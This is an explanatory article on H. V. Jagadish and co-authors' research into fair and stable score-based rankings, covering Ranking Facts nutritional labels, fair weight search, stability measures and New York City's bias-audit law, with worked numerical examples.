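# H. V. Jagadish on fair rankings and nutritional labels for algorithms

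## Jagadish's work on rankings, and why the choice of weights matters

H. V. Jagadish is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who works on databases and the ethics of data science. He and several co-authors have built three systems that let people inspect rankings and datasets, though he is not the first author of any of the three papers. Ke Yang led the work on Ranking Facts (2018), which summarizes how a ranking was made and what it contains in a short, standard "nutritional label" modelled on food labels. Abolfazl Asudeh led a 2019 project that starts with a designer's scoring formula and searches for a similar one that meets a fairness rule. Chenkai Sun led the work on MithraLabel (2019), which labels a dataset for a particular task.

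Jagadish took his doctorate at Stanford and headed the database department at AT&T before he came to Michigan in 1999. He now holds two named chairs there, the Edgar F. Codd Distinguished University Professorship and the Bernard A. Galler Collegiate Professorship. He also directed the Michigan Institute for Data and AI in Society from 2019 to 2025, according to the institute's ten-year report, MIDAS (2026). Jagadish writes on his home page that all his research concerns how to build database systems that people can really use. In his view, a precise but very complex database design is not usable in this sense, because most users never master it well enough to ask the questions it could answer. The nutritional labels apply much the same idea to rankings, whose readers seldom have the time or training to audit a formula.

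### What he has said about responsibility

Most of what Jagadish has said on his own about data ethics concerns the duties of people who build systems. In an interview with Gardiner, in *Impact of Data Science*, he complained of "techies" who stay inside a narrow technical box, and said he wanted every data scientist to see the effect of their work on the world and "own this impact". In a later interview, with Joyce, in *Building an Ethical Framework*, he traced that effect to small daily choices about which variables go into a model, which training data to use, and how to deal with errors and missing values. Setting the weights in a ranking formula is the same kind of choice. His online course makes the related point that a technique may be completely neutral given its assumptions, model and training data, but humans set all of those. Coursera's *Data Science Ethics* page warns that these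 people may pass on their biases without intending to.

Jagadish's essay *The promise and perils of predictive policing based on big data* (2015) comes closest to the subject of rankings. Tax authorities cannot audit every return and customs officers cannot search every bag, so they go after the "most likely" culprits, in effect ranking people and acting on the top of the list. Jagadish uses invented odds to illustrate this. Suppose a typical citizen has a one-in-a-million chance of committing a murder, and a man with friends in a gang has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The man is a thousand times as likely to kill, so it makes statistical sense for the police to watch him. But among a thousand such men, one is a murderer and 999 are innocent. Somebody has to decide how much harm to the 999 is acceptable, and a more accurate algorithm would not settle that question.

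Jagadish has less on record under his own name about accountability in the narrower sense of an owner's duty to answer to outsiders. He told MIDAS that caring about fairness and building fair systems are very different things, and that good practice needs methods, tools, training and institutions that make it "the default, not a heroic extra effort". These measures go beyond individual conscience but are still reform from within. One learner's review on the University of Michigan's *Data Science Ethics* page criticizes his course, saying, "Companies will do what the public will tolerate, not what is ethical." The reviewer thinks the course puts responsibility in the wrong place because it neglects users' rights over their data. This is one anonymous comment, but it raises a fair question about any tool that a company can choose not to use.

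*Responsible Data Management* (Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest statement of the outlook behind the three systems. In it, Jagadish and four co-authors argue that decisions during data collection and preparation profoundly affect how fair, robust and interpretable a system is, and that its builders remain responsible for it after they deploy it. Jagadish had already made part of this case alone in a keynote abstract, *Responsible Data Science* (2019), observing that almost all technical work on responsibility had gone into the algorithm that scores or classifies, and asking for attention to every stage before and after it.

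The 2022 article shows how a step that looks harmless can distort data. Suppose about half of the applicants for a job are women, but women more often leave the gender box blank. A common software setting fills each blank with the most frequent answer, so it records a mostly female group as men. Filtering the data to one affluent Manhattan postcode may similarly change its racial make-up, even if the analyst never filters by race.

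The article compares data to a mirror of the world. A distorted reflection may come from a bad mirror (the measurement is off) or from a faithful mirror held up to a distorted world, and nobody can tell which from the reflection alone. Stoyanovich and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify scientifically whether data carries a bias that originates in society. People have to assume it, based on their beliefs about the world, and state the assumption openly. Their example is the SAT, the American college entrance test, whose mathematics scores differ on average between racial groups. Whether someone wants to correct for the gap depends on whether they think the scores measure academic potential well or mostly reflect preparation courses and family circumstances. This limits all three systems, because software can check whether a ranking meets a fairness rule, but people have to choose the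 rule.

### An admissions formula

All three systems were developed around score-based rankings, in which a formula scores each item and the items are listed in order of score. In these systems, the score is a weighted sum of the item's attributes. Tennis rankings, many credit scores and many funding decisions work roughly like this. In *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes*, Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2019) use the example of an imaginary college admissions officer to explain what can go wrong.

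The officer puts two attributes, school grades and SAT score, on a common scale. She thinks they matter about equally, so she gives each a weight of 0.5, sorts the applicants and takes the top 500. The college wants women to make up at least 40% of the class, or 200 of the 500, but her list contains 150. The formula doesn't use gender, but the shortfall may come from the data. In 2014 women scored about 25 points lower than men on the SAT on average, and a formula that gives half its weight to the SAT carries part of that gap into the ranking. After a few rounds with the software the paper proposes, the officer settles on weights of 0.45 for the SAT and 0.55 for grades.

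The designer should be willing to change the weight partly because she had no firm basis for choosing 0.5. When people rank research proposals or academic departments, they usually have no record of correct answers from which a computer could learn the weights, so they choose them by judgement. The attributes are imperfect too. The SAT is a rough proxy for intelligence and grades are a rough proxy for grit, and neither predicts with certainty how a student will do. Asudeh and colleagues infer that a small change in the weights gives up little that the designer had good reason to keep.

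That freedom can also be abused. American colleges once added "legacy", an applicant's family ties to the college, to their criteria and gave it a high weight to keep down the number of Jewish students, because academic achievement alone would have admitted more of them than the colleges wanted. The formula was explicit, and someone could defend each part of it. Asudeh and colleagues cite this history and accept that their method will not stop intentional discrimination.

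### Weights as directions

A little geometry makes "a small change in the weights" precise. Suppose each item has *d* attributes, with values x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_d, and that higher values are better. The designer picks a list of weights, the weight vector, none of them negative. The score is then

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number and leaves the order unchanged, so weights of (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (100, 100) produce the same ranking. Because only the proportions matter, a weight vector amounts to a direction, which can be drawn on a graph as a ray from the origin through the point (w₁, w₂, …, w_d). Each item is a point on the same graph, and it ranks higher the farther along the ray a perpendicular from that point lands.

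With two attributes, the designer only has to choose one angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The distance between two formulas is the angle between their rays, so equal weights are 45 degrees from a formula that counts only one attribute. The admissions officer's change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.55) moves the ray by less than 6 degrees.

Two applicants, Ann and Beth, have the values (1, 2) and (2, 1). Ann's score is w₁ + 2w₂ and Beth's is 2w₁ + w₂, so Ann leads by w₂ − w₁. They tie at equal weights, and even a slight difference in the weights puts one of them ahead, Beth if the first attribute weighs more and Ann if the second does. Asudeh and colleagues use the term ordering exchange for the set of weight vectors at which two items tie. For Ann and Beth it is the single direction at 45 degrees. A pair has no ordering exchange if one item is better on every attribute. An applicant with (3,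 3), for example, beats both Ann and Beth whatever the weights.

As the ray turns, the ranking stays the same until the ray crosses an ordering exchange, where two neighbours swap places. A designer can therefore choose among infinitely many weight vectors but get only a finite number of rankings. Five items with two attributes have at most ten ordering exchanges and so, leaving ties aside, at most eleven rankings, far fewer than the 120 possible orders. A ranking can change from unfair to fair, under whatever rule the designer has adopted, only at an ordering exchange. In the admissions case, most swaps don't change the number of women in the top 500. That number changes only with a swap at the cut-off, such as when a woman in 501st place overtakes a man in 500th.

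### Fairness and the law

The 40% target is a form of group fairness, which requires a group's share of a good outcome to be close to its share of the population. For rankings, Asudeh and colleagues usually turn this into a limit on how many members of a group appear in the top-k, the first *k* items. An attribute that defines the groups, such as sex or race, is called a sensitive attribute, and a group that the law or the fairness rule protects is called a protected group. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people receive similar treatment. The two kinds of fairness can conflict, and the paper describes them as resting on different views of the world.

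The officer could have met her target more directly by keeping her equal weights and setting a lower cut-off score for women than for men. That would satisfy group fairness, but a man and a woman with identical grades and test scores might get different decisions. It would also be disparate treatment, the explicit use of a protected characteristic in making a decision, which Asudeh and colleagues say is illegal in many jurisdictions. If she changes nothing, she risks disparate impact, in which a rule that does not mention a group harms its members more often than others. New weights are a way to avoid both, since one formula applies to everyone and identical applicants still get identical scores. But the class has 500 places, so admitting 50 more women means admitting 50 fewer men.

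The method's legal standing is less clear than its geometry. The officer ignores gender when she scores an applicant, but she or her software considers gender when choosing the formula. The paper says only that adjusting the weights "may be" preferable for legal reasons, which seems appropriately cautious.

Some people who use these definitions of fairness also criticize them. In 2019 Jagadish moderated a panel on responsibility at SIGMOD, the database conference where Asudeh presented the ranking method. In *The Responsibility Challenge for Data*, the text for that panel, Jagadish, Bonchi and colleagues (2019) wrote that the current definitions of group and individual fairness had not drawn on the vast literature about fairness in the humanities and social sciences. A computer can easily check the number of women in the top 500, but that number may not be the right measure of fairness.

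### The COMPAS data

In the 2019 paper, Asudeh and colleagues test these ideas on data about real defendants in American courts. COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. As part of an investigation into racial bias, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica collected and published data on people whom COMPAS had scored. The version used in the paper covers 6,889 people and includes their demographics, COMPAS scores and information about their offences. About half are African American and about 80% are men.

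ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS made opposite mistakes for Black and white defendants. It more often gave a high-risk label to Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend. White defendants were much more likely to get a lower-risk label and then commit other crimes, according to the passage Stoyanovich (2017) quotes in her lecture slides. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally accurate for both races. Both claims can be true. Crimbrary's *How to Fight Bias with Predictive Policing* (2018) explains that a model can flag Black and white defendants with equal precision and still falsely flag Black defendants more often.

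In their ranking experiments, Asudeh and colleagues set aside COMPAS's predictions and build new rankings from other columns in the data, such as age and the number of earlier offences. A high place on such a list is less clearly a benefit than a college place. In one experiment they imagine that it brings priority for "supportive services or interventions", and a person might welcome the services but dread the interventions. For this data, they therefore usually limit African Americans to at most 60% of the top 30% of the list. A ranking that passes has met that limit on these records, which does not show whether COMPAS itself treats defendants fairly.

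## Ranking Facts: a label that explains a ranking

A reader can know a ranking's formula and still not understand the ranking. Stoyanovich and Goodman, a computer scientist and a law professor, made this point in a 2016 blog post that also proposed the nutritional label. Some rankings, such as the *US News* list of American colleges, disclose their factors and weights. But readers can't tell from these whether a score of 10.5 is high or low, because that depends on the other scores. They also can't tell from the weights which attributes decide the order. Suppose an attribute has a weight of 0.4, but its values run only from 0.70 to 0.72. It can separate two items by at most 0.008 points, while an attribute with a weight of 0.1 and values from 0 to 1 can separate them by up to 0.1.

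The post also describes two kinds of instability. Scores may be so close that neighbouring items are practically tied, or a small change in the weights may produce a very different ranking. Both depend on the data as well as the formula, so Stoyanovich and Goodman wanted a label that would summarize the resulting ranking too. Their mock-up, for a ranking of academic departments, compared the top ten with the whole list, named the most influential attributes and plotted the scores. It left out sensitivity to the weights because measuring that and showing it to readers was still an open problem.

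### Who should do the explaining

Much of the research on algorithmic accountability at the time favoured checks after the fact, such as audits, reverse engineering and cryptographic proofs that a program has a certain property. Stoyanovich and Goodman accept these methods but object that they put the work on the people with the least information. A proof is useful only to someone who already knows what to look for, and people who design their own test cases may find what they expected. Stoyanovich and Goodman argue that more of the burden should fall on the "least cost avoider", a legal term for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, which for a ranking is the vendor.

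In *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018) repeat the argument and present a working tool, Ranking Facts. They point out that without food labels, shoppers would need a chemistry lab to find out what they were eating.

This is a good argument about cost, but it doesn't show that readers can trust the label. The producer of a ranking knows the most about it and has the most to gain from a flattering description. Whoever runs Ranking Facts chooses the sensitive attribute, so a college could test its ranking for fairness by region and leave out sex. If an attribute has many values, the producer must divide them into two groups, and the choice of groups can change whether the ranking is judged fair. No outside body sets the tool's numerical thresholds. Food manufacturers have much less freedom, because regulators decide what a food label must list.

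In *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*, a 2018 post about the finished tool, Stoyanovich and Howe write that labels should let people compare related products, "implying a standard", but they don't supply one. Without a standard, someone other than the producer still needs to check the label, and Stoyanovich and Goodman had called for tools to support external audits.

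### The label for computer science departments

Ranking Facts is a web application. A user uploads a table or picks one of three built-in datasets, which cover computer science departments, the COMPAS defendants and 1,000 people in a German credit file. The user then chooses the scoring attributes and their weights, previews the ranking and generates a label for it. Yang and colleagues write that the label has six widgets but name only five: Recipe, Ingredients, Stability, Fairness and Diversity. Stoyanovich and Howe list the same five. Each widget has a short overview and a more detailed view.

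The department data include publication counts, the number of faculty, the region and average scores on the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools. The Recipe widget lists each attribute in the ranking formula and its weight. The Ingredients widget lists the attributes most strongly associated with a high rank, whether or not they are in the formula. In the example, GRE score is in the formula but hardly affects the result, because the range and median of GRE scores are very similar in the top ten and in the whole list, as the detailed view shows. A reader who saw only the formula might wrongly conclude that a department could rise in the ranking by admitting students with better test scores.

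The Diversity widget shows the make-up of the top ten beside that of the full list. All ten top departments are large. That may suit someone who wants a ranking that rewards size, but a student looking for a small department can see that the top of this list won't help.

The Fairness widget applies three tests, here to large and small departments:

- **Proportion** checks group fairness in the top-k taken as a whole.
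- **FA\*IR**, a published method for fair rankings, checks the top one, the top two and so on down to the top-k. A ranking can fail if it puts all the members of a group near the bottom of the top ten.
- **The pairwise measure**, which the team was still developing, estimates how likely a member of the group is to rank above a non-member.

Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if only chance were at work, and the widget uses it to label the ranking "fair" or "unfair". Suppose a top ten contains no small departments. If half of all departments are small, the probability of this happening by chance is about one in a thousand, so a test would call the ranking unfair. If only a quarter are small, the probability is 5.6%, and the ranking would pass under the customary 5% cut-off. "Fair" therefore means only that the test found no convincing evidence of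 a difference, which is more likely when the group is small or the list is short.

To measure stability, the tool fits a straight line to the scores in rank order, once for the top ten and once for the whole list. In the departments example, a ranking counts as unstable if the slope is 0.25 or lower, because neighbouring scores are then close together. This is a rough measure, since doubling every weight doubles the slope without changing the order. The threshold therefore means little unless the scores are on a fixed scale, and the paper doesn't specify one. Close scores also don't always mean that the order is sensitive to the weights, because a department that is slightly better than another on every attribute ranks above it under any positive weights.

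Ranking Facts could handle only sensitive attributes with two values, so it could test fairness by sex if the data recorded two sexes, but not across several ethnic groups at once. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are working on broader measures. They also plan to have the tool suggest modified formulas, the subject of the 2019 work on fair ranking schemes. Their paper is a four-page demonstration with no user study, so it doesn't show whether readers understand the label or make better decisions with it.

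### Stability as a share of the possible weights

Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, took up the problem that the 2016 mock-up had left open. They start from the set of all weight vectors that produce a given ranking, which they call its region. The stability of a ranking *r* is the size of its region R(r) divided by the size of the set U of all allowed weight vectors:

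S(r) = vol(R(r)) / vol(U).

In other words, it is the probability that a weight vector drawn at random from the allowed ones gives exactly the same ranking. With two attributes, the volumes are simply angles. The paper's example has five job candidates, relabelled here in order of their score at equal weights:

| Candidate | Aptitude | Experience | Score with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.48 |
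| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.38 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.36 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.82 | 1.35 |
| E | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.34 |

If experience has less than about 0.91 times the weight of aptitude, E overtakes D. If it has more than 1.2 times the weight, C overtakes B. Between those limits the order stays the same. Measured as angles, the limits are about 8 degrees apart out of a possible 90, so the ranking's stability is about 0.09.

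With more attributes, exact volumes are hard to compute, so the software draws many sets of weights at random and counts how often they produce the ranking. A producer can also narrow the allowed weights. For example, an employer who thinks aptitude should count about twice as much as experience might accept any ratio within 20% of two, and the software then lists the most stable rankings in that range.

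Asudeh and colleagues also suggest that readers use the measure to check for cherry-picking. If a ranking appears only under a tiny range of weights, its producer may have searched for it. They tried this on CSMetrics, which ranks computer science institutions by a mix of citations already received and predicted future citations. A single number sets the balance, and the default gives past citations a weight of 0.3. Varying that number from 0 to 1 produces 336 different rankings of the top 100 institutions. The default ranking has a stability of 0.0032 and is only the 108th most stable. The most stable ranking appears under about 2% of the weights and moves Cornell from 11th place into the top ten, replacing Toronto.

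In the paper's example, Cornell uses these figures to demand that CSMetrics justify its choice. The demand would be reasonable, but the figures are weak evidence of manipulation. The average stability across the 336 rankings is about 0.0030, so the published ranking is slightly above average, and it is more stable than about two-thirds of the alternatives. Low values are also normal for long lists. In tests on a diamond retailer's catalogue, stability fell from around 0.01 for 100 diamonds to less than 0.000001 for 100,000, because more items create more ordering exchanges.

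The same caution applies to the paper's best-known result, about the world ranking of men's national football teams. At the time, FIFA, the sport's governing body, scored each team by adding its average results for the current year to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 times its averages for the three years before. Asudeh and colleagues examined the top 100 teams and allowed the weights to move by no more than 1.8 degrees. FIFA's ranking was not among the 100 most stable rankings in that range. Tunisia was above Mexico in the published ranking but below it in the most stable one. Asudeh and colleagues conclude that FIFA should not trust this ranking to seed the World Cup. But the result doesn't show which team deserved the higher place, or how many of the other changes were trivial.

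FIFA has since abandoned that formula. An early version of *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* came out in April 2018, and a new method took effect in August. *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* (2019) repeated the test, but with the old weights. Under the new method, which FIFA calls "SUM", a team gains or loses points after each match:

new points = old points + I × (W − Wₑ).

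Here I is the importance of the match, from 5 for some friendlies to 60 for the late rounds of a World Cup. W is the result, normally 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a defeat, and Wₑ is the result expected from the two teams' points. In an example FIFA gives, a team with 1,300 points beats one with 1,500 in a qualifier and gains 17 points.

The score is no longer a weighted sum of yearly averages, so the 2018 test doesn't apply directly. But people still chose the importance values by judgement. FIFA also set teams' starting points by their places in the old ranking, four points apart, so the new system began with the order that Asudeh and colleagues had questioned. FIFA gave other reasons for the change, including that teams could protect their position by avoiding friendlies.

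### Which changes matter

Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, argue that exact matching is too blunt because it counts any change as a failure, whether the change replaces the winner or swaps two nearly tied items at the bottom. For example, the full order of the five job candidates stays the same under only 9% of the weights, but A stays first under about two-thirds of them, which is the figure an employer with one job to fill would care about.

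Chen and Jagadish therefore ask the user to define a distance between rankings. A ranking at distance *x* from the published one has a credit of e⁻ˣ, so an identical ranking has a credit of 1 and a very different one has a credit close to 0. General stability is the average credit over all the allowed weights. Setting the distance to infinity for every non-identical ranking reproduces the 2018 measure.

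Their small example has four possible rankings, which take up 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the weights. Call them P, Q, R and S. P and S each have an exact stability of 0.2. But P is at distance 1 from both Q and R, while S is at distance 4 from them, and P and S are at distance 5 from each other. The general stabilities are

P: 0.2 + 0.6e⁻¹ + 0.2e⁻⁵ = 0.4221

S: 0.2 + 0.6e⁻⁴ + 0.2e⁻⁵ = 0.2123.

P comes out as about twice as robust, because most other weights lead to something similar to it.

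Real rankings can show an even larger contrast. Chen and Jagadish ranked 30 universities on eight attributes and drew two million random weight vectors. Only ten reproduced the full order, an exact stability of 0.000005, yet at least four of the original top five stayed in the top five in 98% of draws. In another test, they made small changes to the weights in a ranking of 500 universities. The top 100 stayed exactly the same in only 7% of draws, but on average more than 98 of the original 100 remained. Dropping out of the top 100 could still matter a great deal to a university just inside the cutoff.

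The new measure is more informative, but it requires the producer to choose how to measure the distance between rankings. For the 30 universities, general stability is 0.9933 under a distance that gives each place half the importance of the one above it. That distance almost ignores everything below the top ten. It also gives even the most different ranking a credit of at least 0.32, so a score of 0.99 is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. A label that reported either 0.000005 or 0.9933 without naming the distance would mislead its readers.

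Chen and Jagadish are also more cautious about stability. The 2018 paper helped producers search for stable rankings and called them "intrinsically likely to be more meaningful". The 2026 paper treats stability only as a measure of robustness and warns that a highly stable ranking is not necessarily the most appropriate one.

### New York's experience with published bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 offers some indirect evidence about whether mandatory disclosure works. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The law avoids one weakness of Ranking Facts by specifying which groups to compare, based on sex and race or ethnicity. It also specifies the main statistic, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If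 a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. This took six researchers hundreds of hours, because the city kept no public collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The other companies didn't necessarily break the law, since employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their tools.

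The published numbers were often hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Most of the reported impact ratios were above 0.8, but 70% of the ratios could fall below that level if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely, but the figure was still 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's own definition.

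Employers could also pool their data with other companies' data, so an employer's published audit might include few or none of its own applicants. Some audits used invented test data, and one of these took its scores from a random number generator. For tools that score applicants, audits under the law measure the share of each group that scores above the median, although an employer may set its cut-off elsewhere. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

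An automatically generated label would avoid some of the clerical errors in these audits, but it would still depend on the data that the producer supplied. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection, permanent copies of old audits and a standard machine-readable format, all of which would be just as useful for ranking labels.

Enforcement has also been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, testified that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", partly because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department has since become more aggressive in general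 and has more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

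## Designing Fair Ranking Schemes: finding fairer weights close to the chosen ones

A label can show that a ranking fails a fairness rule, but the designer then has to find better weights. Asudeh and colleagues built software to help with this. The designer supplies a weight vector and a fairness oracle, which is any yes-or-no test of a ranked list. If the ranking produced by those weights fails the test, the software searches for the weight vector at the smallest angle to the original whose ranking passes. If no weights pass, the software reports that. The designer can accept a suggestion, or try other weights and search again.

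The oracle checks only the finished list, so the method works with many kinds of fairness rules, including limits on several overlapping groups at once. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which way to adjust the weights, so the software has to go through the possible rankings.

### Sweeping through the rankings

With two attributes, x and y, the software starts with a ray along the x-axis, where only x counts, and turns it towards the y-axis. It sorts the items by x and calculates the angle at which each pair of neighbours would tie, called an ordering exchange. Then it moves the ray to the nearest exchange, swaps the two items, and calculates where each will tie with its new neighbour. After every swap it runs the oracle on the new list. When adjacent ranges of angles pass, it joins them into one satisfactory region. It stores the angles at which each region starts and ends.

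The software does this once for each dataset. When a designer proposes weights, the software finds where they fall among the stored angles by binary search, which halves the possible places at every step. Weights inside a satisfactory region need no change. Otherwise, the software suggests the weights at the nearest border of such a region.

A five-item dataset in the paper can illustrate the method. Suppose the items are job candidates, t4 and t5 are women, and the employer wants one woman and one man in the top two.

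| Candidate | x | y | Score x + y | Score x + 0.84y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 (man) | 1 | 3.5 | 4.50 | 3.94 |
| t2 (man) | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.60 | 4.10 |
| t3 (man) | 1.91 | 2.3 | 4.21 | 3.84 |
| t4 (woman) | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.10 | 3.81 |
| t5 (woman) | 3.2 | 0.9 | 4.10 | 3.96 |

Equal weights fail because they put two men, t2 and t1, at the top. The sweep starts from x alone, which also fails because it puts two women there. When y's weight reaches about 0.615 times x's, t2 overtakes t4, and the top two become t5 and t2, a woman and a man. At about 0.846 times, t1 overtakes t5, and men hold both places for all the remaining weights. The only satisfactory region therefore runs from about 32 to 40 degrees. Equal weights lie at 45 degrees, so a turn of about 5 degrees reaches the score x + 0.84y, just inside the region. This score gives x 54% of the total weight and y 46%.

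The software itself would suggest weights exactly on the border, where t1 and t5 tie for second place and the outcome depends on the tie-break. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, objects that the 2019 method does not properly handle ties. Cai also points out that the closest passing weights are inherently unstable, because moving them slightly back towards the original weights breaks the rule.

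Cai's alternative looks for the passing selection with the highest total score under the original formula, then picks weights well inside the range that produces it. In the example, t2 and t5 are the top two everywhere in the satisfactory region, so the employer could use weights of about 58% and 42% and hire the same people. These weights are farther from equal, but rounding them or correcting a small error in the data is less likely to change the result.

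### Three or more attributes

With three attributes, a direction takes two angles to describe, much like latitude and longitude. The weights at which two items tie now form a plane. For items with the values (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 1), it is

w₁ + 2w₂ − 2w₃ = 0.

With more attributes, the boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions. Each pair of items can add a boundary, so the 6,889 people in the COMPAS data could produce nearly 24 million. These boundaries divide the space of weights into a vast number of regions, each with its own ranking. An exact search would have to find the closest point in every region whose ranking passes the fairness test, which is far too slow for a designer waiting for a result.

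Asudeh and colleagues therefore divide the space of angles into a grid of small cells. The software searches each cell until it finds weights that pass. If a cell has none, it gets the closest passing weights found elsewhere. The software can then answer a query just by looking up the cell that contains the query's weights. The paper proves that the suggested weights are at most two cell diameters farther from the original than the best possible answer.

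That proof assumes the software finds passing weights in every cell that contains some. To work out which boundaries cross a cell, the paper treats the boundaries as flat when plotted by angle, but they are generally curved, like the shortest route between two distant cities on a flat map. The software's suggestions still pass, because it runs the oracle on all the weights it stores, but it could miss closer weights that also pass.

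A simpler approach is to draw random weights near the original until some pass. This needs no preparation, but Asudeh and colleagues prove that no fixed number of draws can guarantee even a small chance of success, because the region of passing weights can be arbitrarily thin. In a test on the COMPAS data, they allowed up to 500 draws within 9 degrees of each of 100 weight vectors. The search found no passing weights for 27 of these vectors, though some may have existed.

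*MithraRanking* (Guan, Asudeh and colleagues, 2019) presents a web tool that uses this kind of sampling. The user sets the weights with sliders, writes rules such as a limit of 50% on people aged 56 or over in the top 30%, and decides how far the weights may move. The tool suggests the closest fair weights it has found, the most stable ranking, and a ranking that is both fair and more stable than the original. If it finds no fair ranking, the user can take more samples, allow a bigger change, start from different weights or conclude that the data are unsuitable. The user can also relax the fairness rule, so an owner who wants a "fair" result can get one that way.

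Once the preparation was complete, the grid method answered each query in less than 0.2 milliseconds, while sorting the COMPAS list alone took 25 milliseconds. The preparation is the slow part. Cai (2025), in *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection*, reimplemented the underlying search for three or more attributes, and it did not finish within 20 hours in almost every setting. Cai's own algorithms were thousands of times faster where a comparison was possible, but they ran on 64 threads and the older search ran on one.

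For large datasets, Asudeh and colleagues suggest preparing the grid from a random sample. They tested this on 1.3 million records of American flights, ranked by departure delay, arrival delay and taxiing time after landing. The fairness rule limited how far each of four big airlines' share of the top 10% could exceed its share of all flights. Preparation with 1,000 records took 20 minutes, and every set of weights in the resulting grid also met the rule on the full data. This is good evidence that a sample can be used in place of the dataset it came from, but it doesn't show that weights tuned on one year's applicants will meet the rule the next year, when the applicants may be different.

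### How small the changes are

Asudeh and colleagues write that their method usually needs "only small changes" to the proposed weights. Their main evidence is a COMPAS test with three scoring attributes and the usual 60% limit on African Americans in the top 30%. Of 100 random weight vectors, 52 met the limit. For each of the other 48, the software found a vector that met it less than 0.6 radians (34 degrees) away, and for 38 of them the distance was less than 0.4 radians (23 degrees).

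The paper also gives these distances as cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction. This can make a large change in weights look small. A turn of 0.4 radians gives a similarity of 0.92, but with two attributes it changes equal weights to about 71% and 29%. A turn of 0.6 radians changes them to about 84% and 16%. An admissions officer who thinks grades and test scores matter about equally could hardly accept 71% and 29% as the same judgement. In the paper's admissions example, the officer's weights turn by only about 0.1 radians.

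How far the weights must move depends on how closely the scoring attributes correlate with group membership. In another test, the score rewarded youth and a high number of juvenile offences. With a limit of 60 African Americans in the top 100, passing weights were never more than 0.11 radians (about 6 degrees) away. With a limit of 70 people aged 35 or under, the only passing weights gave age less than a quarter of the total, so a designer who started from equal weights would have to turn them by 27 degrees. The larger change is expected, because the score favoured young people and the rule limited their number. Designers are most likely to need help in cases like this, where an attribute they value also separates the groups.

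Cai's 2025 paper instead set a limit in advance on how far the weights could change. The weights added up to 1, and none could move by more than 0.05. In a COMPAS test with six attributes, African Americans had to make up between 40% and 60% of the top 50. Of 50 random weight vectors, 44 failed this requirement, and only 8 of those could be repaired within the limit. Cai also used the entrance exam results of about 385,000 candidates for the Indian Institutes of Technology, about a quarter of them women. Women had to make up between 9% and 41% of the top 100. Of the 50 weight vectors, 48 failed, and only 3 of those could be repaired.

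These rules are harder to meet than the one in the main 2019 test, partly because they apply to much shorter lists. The two sets of results therefore don't contradict each other, but they do show that often no small change to the weights makes a ranking fair. When such a change existed, the selected people's total score under the original formula fell only slightly, by less than half a percent on average with the better of Cai's two algorithms on the COMPAS data.

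### Changing the list instead of the formula

A designer who can't find suitable weights could keep the formula and reorder its output. Ranking Facts uses FA\*IR as a test, but Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) also present it as a way to build a list. The method keeps the scores and moves candidates until the list passes. For a minimum share of 40%, one version of the rule requires at least one member of the protected group in the first five places and two in the first nine. A search for economists on the job site XING returned one woman in the top ten, so that list failed.

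Reordering can reach the target whenever the group has enough candidates, but new weights can't move a woman above rivals who beat her on every attribute. However, reordering may put a candidate ahead of a higher-scoring one because of her group. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the method for "positive actions", policies that deliberately help under-represented groups.

### Whether new weights avoid the legal problem

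Asudeh and colleagues offer new weights to avoid separate cut-offs for different groups. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores, use different cut-offs, or "otherwise alter the results" because of race or sex. But a rejected candidate could argue that choosing weights for their effect on the groups makes the formula itself disparate treatment.

Under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the legal risk of changing weights may depend on when an employer changes them. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the court also said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to people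 of all races before anyone takes it. An employer that tunes its weights on old data and announces them in advance is arguably designing a test, while changing the weights after seeing who would be hired is closer to what New Haven did. Cai cites the case as a risk for methods that intervene after scoring, but the admissions officer in the 2019 paper also changes her formula after seeing the list.

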